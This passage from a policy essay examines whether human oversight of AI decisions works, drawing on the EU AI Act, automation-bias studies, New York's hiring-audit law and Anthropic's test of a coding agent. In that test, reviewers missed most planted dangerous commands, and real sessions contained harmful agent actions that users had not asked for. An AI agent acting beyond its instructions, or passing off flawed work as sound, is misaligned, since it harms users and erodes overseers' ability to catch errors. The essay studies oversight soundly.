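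The draft standard's clauses on overload and bias testing may also help, but DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider might test the program with rested volunteers who have plenty of time, and the results would be a poor guide to how two recruiters perform at the end of a day with 10,000 files. The employer should therefore test its own reviewers with planted errors, as the bank could test its loan officer. The "forced error" that AESIA's guide lists among its measures for awareness seems to be a similar test.

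Without such tests, automation bias is hard to prove. A single bad decision seldom proves it, since the reviewer may have had other reasons for agreeing with the program. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of many decisions. An authority would need a psychologist in the 115-second case, but hardly in the six-second case, where simple division shows that nobody read the files.

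A provider that wants to avoid blame for automation bias could also design the program to present its recommendations as so uncertain that reviewers reject good ones along with bad ones. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the employer and the applicants would suffer from those mistakes. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm to keep people from deferring to machines.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and cover other biases as well. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as the evidence changed. This would be demanding for a small employer, which can't be expected to follow the psychology journals, and researchers do not yet agree on what causes these biases or how to correct them. Laux and Ruschemeier's alternative, a checklist that psychologists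 review regularly, is more realistic.

### Rights in the hands of standards bodies

The Act leaves the meaning of "effective" open, and the technical standard will supply much of it. Critics object that private bodies in which industry has a strong influence will settle questions about people's rights. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture standardisation. A complainant before the European Ombudsman had asked the Commission what transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on their AI committee are.

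Standards bodies have long experience with questions that have measurable answers, such as how much force a toy must withstand, but EU courts judge discrimination largely by context, without a fixed ratio. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers its hiring program fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If ten men and ten women apply and the program selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the program fails the test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who followed the 80 per cent rule could miss unlawful discrimination or report it where there was none.

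The draft on oversight contains similar choices under more technical headings. One clause limits the residual risk when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. Whoever sets that limit for a hiring program is deciding how many people it may wrongly reject.

Defenders of the process reply that it is open. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on an earlier draft under the Act, which covered quality management. He says 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the European trade union confederation, a consumer group and the network of equality bodies. But only the national bodies vote, and small organisations may not have an engineer to spare for months of meetings.

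A faster procedure has also made comments less useful. To speed up the late AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft may skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well, with comments from the enquiry going into the next version of the standard. If the oversight draft takes this route, a trade union that asked in September 2026 for a minimum review time could see the standard come into use without one. CEN and CENELEC defend the measure as exceptional and temporary, and say that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

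Public institutions keep several controls over the standards. The Commission decides whether to publish a standard's reference, which creates the presumption of conformity, and it sees some drafts early. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the trade union confederation, reports that the draft on risk management went to the Commission before the public enquiry. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications". It must also issue guidelines on how to apply the Act's requirements, and the Omnibus requires these to cover Article 26 as well. The presumption does not bind a court that applies the GDPR or discrimination law.

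DIN sells the draft standard from €105.20, but an applicant should not have to pay to find out what "effective" oversight means. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the Commission had been wrong to refuse access to several of them, most of which concerned toys.

Somebody has to make the word precise, and the alternatives to a standards committee have drawbacks. If each provider decided alone, the public would have no draft to criticise, and waiting for a court to rule on review times could take years. Engineers and psychologists should specify how to test oversight, for example how many wrong scores to plant and how to record what reviewers do with them. The Commission should set out in its guidelines how many of those errors reviewers must catch before an employer may rely on the reviewers, because that decision determines how many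 applicants are wrongly denied a chance at a job.

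## Evidence on whether the rules work

Anyone setting the number of planted errors that reviewers must catch needs to know the number that people usually catch. Most lawmakers who made human oversight compulsory did not ask what that number was. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance texts and other documents from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. None required anyone to test, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it.

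### How well people catch errors

Green concluded from the research of the time that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police officers in London who monitored a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake with programs that advise on release before trial, often overriding advice to release a defendant. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Both groups had full authority to disagree with the program, so authority alone did not produce good oversight. As an exception, Green mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their program's errors.

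*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, gives a broader but rougher answer by pooling more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Compared with the better of the two, the combination gained when people alone outperformed the AI system and lost when the system alone outperformed people.

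The people in these experiments may still have caught errors. Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those errors but overturns 90 correct decisions, leaving 130 claims wrong instead of 100. A legislature might still want the reviewer if the 60 families she helped would have lost their homes and the 90 she harmed only had to wait a week. Most of these experiments measure average accuracy, which doesn't account for how serious each error is.

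The same three researchers have since built an automated version of their review, in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers only generative AI and had reached 420 papers by late October. As in their 2024 review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 gap looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence that the gap has grown. The figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters measured how the AI did by itself. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage of the process, which they describe as a sanity check.

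Few of these experiments put professionals in the position of an overseer under the AI Act. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report one that did, which the European Commission's research centre ran in the summer of 2023. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

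Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the programs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those advised by the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased advice as readily as the fair advice. Without a program, they had slightly favoured women. The fair program removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. The generic program also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not remove the existing bias over nationality.

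The professionals often went against the programs' advice, so blind deference does not explain this result. Even when a program clearly preferred one applicant, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Even this weak influence reversed the direction of the bias. The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the generic program, which predicted performance more accurately (about 92 per cent, against 85 for the fair one). That makes the experiment harsher than a test of attention alone, but arguably more realistic, since employers also pay recruiters for results. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment cannot show how recruiters behave when they meet the applicants and risk a lawsuit.

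Reviewers can contribute most when an AI system has low confidence in its answer, but they also defer to it then. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were shown a model's two best candidate answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. They took the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer in only 29 per cent of cases, which shows that a reviewer can sense a problem and still be unable to fix it. The questions were chosen because they were hard, so the figures are weak evidence about routine work.

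The largest recent test concerns AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests from the company's coding agent. The figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are for harmless, routine commands. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced an ordinary request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

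Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

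Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with the automated check, and the test has a weakness that favours this conclusion. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. Even if the true catch rate were three times as high as in the experiment, however, most dangerous commands would get through. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent under the automated check. But users choose their mode, and cautious users may choose differently from careless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

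Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the same agent proposes before it starts work. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste, not danger. Still, they suggest that people do read a proposal when it describes something they care about in words they understand, which fits Baum and colleagues' case for exercising control before an agent starts.

Some human checks do work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared an AI system that carries out social science research unaided with one that must stop for human approval at set points. The unaided system turned weak designs and infeasible analyses into papers that looked ready to publish. With the checkpoints, many of these flaws were caught earlier or went no further. The improvement was largest on a historical dataset that few published papers discuss, where the model's knowledge was weakest. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues'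 finding that people help most where they are better than the machine. However, the second system also divided up the work differently, so the human reviewers may not account for all of the improvement.

These findings matter in practice because organisations rely heavily on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. In that study, 74 per cent of the systems depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

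### What improves oversight

The AI Act requires training for overseers. Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias, but the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

More time per decision probably helps. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people who had longer to decide followed an AI system's suggestion less closely. But the decline from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers suggests that a long shift can undo the benefit. A rule that set only a minimum time per case would not prevent this, because an employer could comply by giving reviewers two minutes per file for nine hours.

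The evidence on whether explanations help people use AI seems contradictory. The studies Green reviewed found that explanations did not help people use a program's predictions well. Sometimes explanations made people trust wrong advice more, even when they had nothing to do with how the program worked. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and repeated practice using it. But *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation.

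Both findings could be true. If explanations just make people accept more advice, they will raise scores when the advice is usually good and lower them when it is bad. *AutoAnalysis* uses people who had no AI as its comparison, so it doesn't measure whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. Its finding is also a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. The older, less favourable results are more relevant to oversight, because an overseer's job is to notice bad advice.

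One problem is that people use shortcuts to judge what a language model tells them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An explanation written by the same model is also fluent, so people may trust it for the same reason.

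The most promising remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people, comparing ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to engage, for example by making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The forced designs reduced over-reliance more, but people liked them least. Similarly, in the 2026 study of low-confidence questions, when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer, they did not show the same tendency to be helped by right suggestions and misled by wrong ones. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

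*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded what people did. The people who were least misled tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked the chatbot's response, while those who were most misled kept going back to it. Careful people may both work this way and be harder to mislead, so the study does not prove that an enforced pause would make a careless reader careful.

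An independent first judgement takes nearly as much labour as having no program. With a hiring program, recruiters would have to read every application before seeing its score, which defeats the purpose of buying the program. A sensible compromise is to require an independent first judgement for a random sample of cases and for all cases with serious consequences.

Chesterman wants a soldier to know that she will answer for a strike, and some experimental evidence supports this kind of personal accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The automation was far simpler than today's, and the participants answered to a researcher, not a court. In real institutions,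 fear of blame can also distort decisions. The public blames a judge more for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone who would not have, which may be one reason judges override advice to release. What an overseer must answer for therefore matters as much as whether she must answer, because she will refuse too often if she is held accountable only for harm that follows an approval.

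Organisations can also choose a better system, but a system's unaided accuracy is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39 per cent of one system's work and 30 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability. An organisation that needed ten reviewers for the first system would need fewer than eight for the second.

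### Disclosure by employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether companies disclose what the law tells them to. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the result, and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid biased tools. Its designers expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, which would lead employers to look for fairer tools.

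*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. It may cover only one of two firms that use the same software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Some of the 391 employers may have had no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email, as the law allows. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart from violations, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.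 The study's term for this is "null compliance".

The published audits are also a poor guide to the tools that employers have not reported. Nearly all met the 80 per cent rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates, but an employer whose tool did worse has a good reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the employer's own published figures could cost much more. Employers can also avoid publishing because the law in effect lets them decide whether it applies to them.

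Official enforcement did not make up for this. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. The New York State Comptroller then audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). No court has confirmed these possible breaches, but differences of legal opinion can't easily explain so large a gap.

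The comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had most trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, because it depended on the disclosures it was supposed to enforce. A regulator could avoid this by asking software suppliers for lists of their customers, or by inspecting employers at random, but the city's law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

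Colorado's new act closes part of the gap, because employers cannot avoid it by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview. But it leaves finding employers that don't disclose to an attorney general's office with hardly any extra staff.

### Public registers

Governments that publish lists of their own algorithms have similar trouble. New York City publishes a yearly report of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. A state audit in 2026 noted that the city relies on the agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman replied that the report published in March listed a record number of tools. That number may reflect better reporting or more tools, but it doesn't show how many are missing from the report.

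In Britain, central government departments have had to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools since 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register contained only 33 records in January 2025. The state had no commercial secrets to protect and no lawsuits to fear from rivals, so the low number probably has more to do with staff time and the lack of a penalty. Auditors could test a register with little effort by checking whether the tools in a random sample of recent software contracts appear in it.

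### What people do with the information

Even when employers disclose information, it may not help the person who receives it. The student investigators in New York found the audit reports hard to locate and hard to use. A job seeker who found one would learn how a tool had treated groups of people, but not how it would treat her. She would also have nothing to compare the results with, because no law requires employers to publish data on bias among their human recruiters.

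Experiments on explanations mostly measure how people feel about a decision. Yurrita and colleagues, in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), showed 267 people descriptions of a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made the treatment seem fairer in terms of information, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but neither result shows that anyone could have overturned a wrong refusal.

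Feeling fairly treated can even work against the applicant, because she is less likely to check the records behind a refusal if the letter persuades her that it was reasonable. A better experiment would use refusals that contain a known mistake. Half of the applicants would get a standard letter, and the other half would get one that lists the data used and the change that would have reversed the result. The researchers would then count how many mistakes each group got corrected. This would measure the effect the Court of Justice had in mind when it tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision.

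Labels on AI-generated content can reduce trust in material that deserves it. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi report two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. People seemed to assume that no human had been involved.

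Readers thus used a label about a text's origin to judge whether the text was true, which the label could not show. That inference is more reasonable for deepfakes, because a video's origin is much of what makes it misleading. For ordinary text, this result makes the AI Act's exception for articles that a person has reviewed look wiser. General warnings about reliability may have even less effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

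### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, rather than have governments remove people and let programs decide. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or an elected body would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could start.

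Whether an algorithm belongs in a decision would depend, outside a set of outright bans, on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved to be:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

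If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the two together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will do the job. The agency would keep checking after the launch, for instance by comparing how often officials override the algorithm for people of different races. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example for the approval stage. City departments there have needed the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018.

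While legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it if the tests showed that it failed to prevent harm. The adopted Act requires effective oversight but no such test. The draft technical standard's clauses on testing for automation bias come closer to what Walter proposed.

Ordinary records cannot replace these tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that if an organisation records only whether a reviewer accepted or rejected each result, nobody can later distinguish careful approval from automatic approval. The reviewer who corrected 60 errors and created 90 would have 150 rejections on record, which would make her look vigilant. A useful test has to count both the wrong outputs reviewers accept and the right ones they reject.

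Green also wants to change who gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who complained of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The case is another example of the moral crumple zone. If the chief had first had to prove in public that detectives could tell good matches from bad ones, people would have argued about his decision to use the system as well as the detectives' carelessness.

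One objection to Green's proposal is that it requires evidence that human oversight works, but not that people decide well alone. He would have people decide alone unless the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, even though he accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials. In asylum cases like those in Miami, where the outcome depended heavily on the judge, unaided people would probably fail the kind of test that Green sets for oversight. A fairer rule would compare people alone, the program alone, and the two together on the same cases.

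Testing also works poorly for discretionary decisions, such as how long to delay an eviction, because they have no agreed right answer. Small councils could not afford their own experiments, but a national body could run one test for every council that uses the same software. Reviewers who know they are being tested will also be more alert than usual. Planting errors in their normal work, with their general consent, would avoid this.

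Such tests would at least give lawmakers specific figures to debate. Few people would call oversight effective if reviewers caught 14 per cent of dangerous outputs, as in the Anthropic study. If they caught 80 per cent, its effectiveness would depend on what happened to the people affected by the outputs they missed.

### What error rates leave out

Another reply to Green is that he measures the wrong thing. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects human oversight with fairness in three ways. Overseers may correct bias and error, they give victims someone to hold responsible, since nobody can sue a program, and they can bring empathy to a decision. For example, a teacher who sees a pupil's marks fall can talk to him, learn that he is looking after his younger siblings, and give him more time, whereas a grading program would just record the low marks.

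Only the first of these is a claim about errors, and the Commission's experiment counts against it. Corrêa and colleagues concede that overseers may rely too much on the system and may lack time or knowledge, but they still think an extra safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. That view is too generous when a safeguard makes the results worse or leads a city to buy a program it would otherwise have rejected.

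The argument from accountability is stronger, because a person can answer for a decision without being especially accurate. But it does not require anyone to review each case. The head of a welfare agency can answer for everything its software does, and it makes more sense to hold her accountable than a clerk because she can change the software. The argument therefore supports making a named, senior person with real power over the system responsible for it, which is close to what Green wants.

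The arguments from empathy and dignity do depend on someone looking at the individual case. Green himself cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A more accurate algorithm would not remove that complaint, and neither would a reviewer who spends six seconds on a file. Such a brief review might make it worse, because the applicant would wrongly believe that somebody had considered her case. The teacher in the example helps by talking to the pupil, not by signing off the grade.

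So these values can be measured, even if error rates don't capture them. An inspector can check how long reviewers spend on a case, whether the person affected can speak to a reviewer, and how often what that person says changes the result. Corrêa and colleagues find that the AI Act only partly supports the aims they describe. They note that, among other gaps, it has no provision on the duration of oversight or on oversight by the organisation as a whole.

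People subject to these decisions may also want something other than the oversight its defenders want for them. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, participants saw the procedure as fairer when there was a way to contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. The participants only imagined being refused, and people who have actually lost a benefit may feel differently. If the result holds, though, a legislature that can fund only one should fund staff to hear appeals rather than staff to approve decisions.
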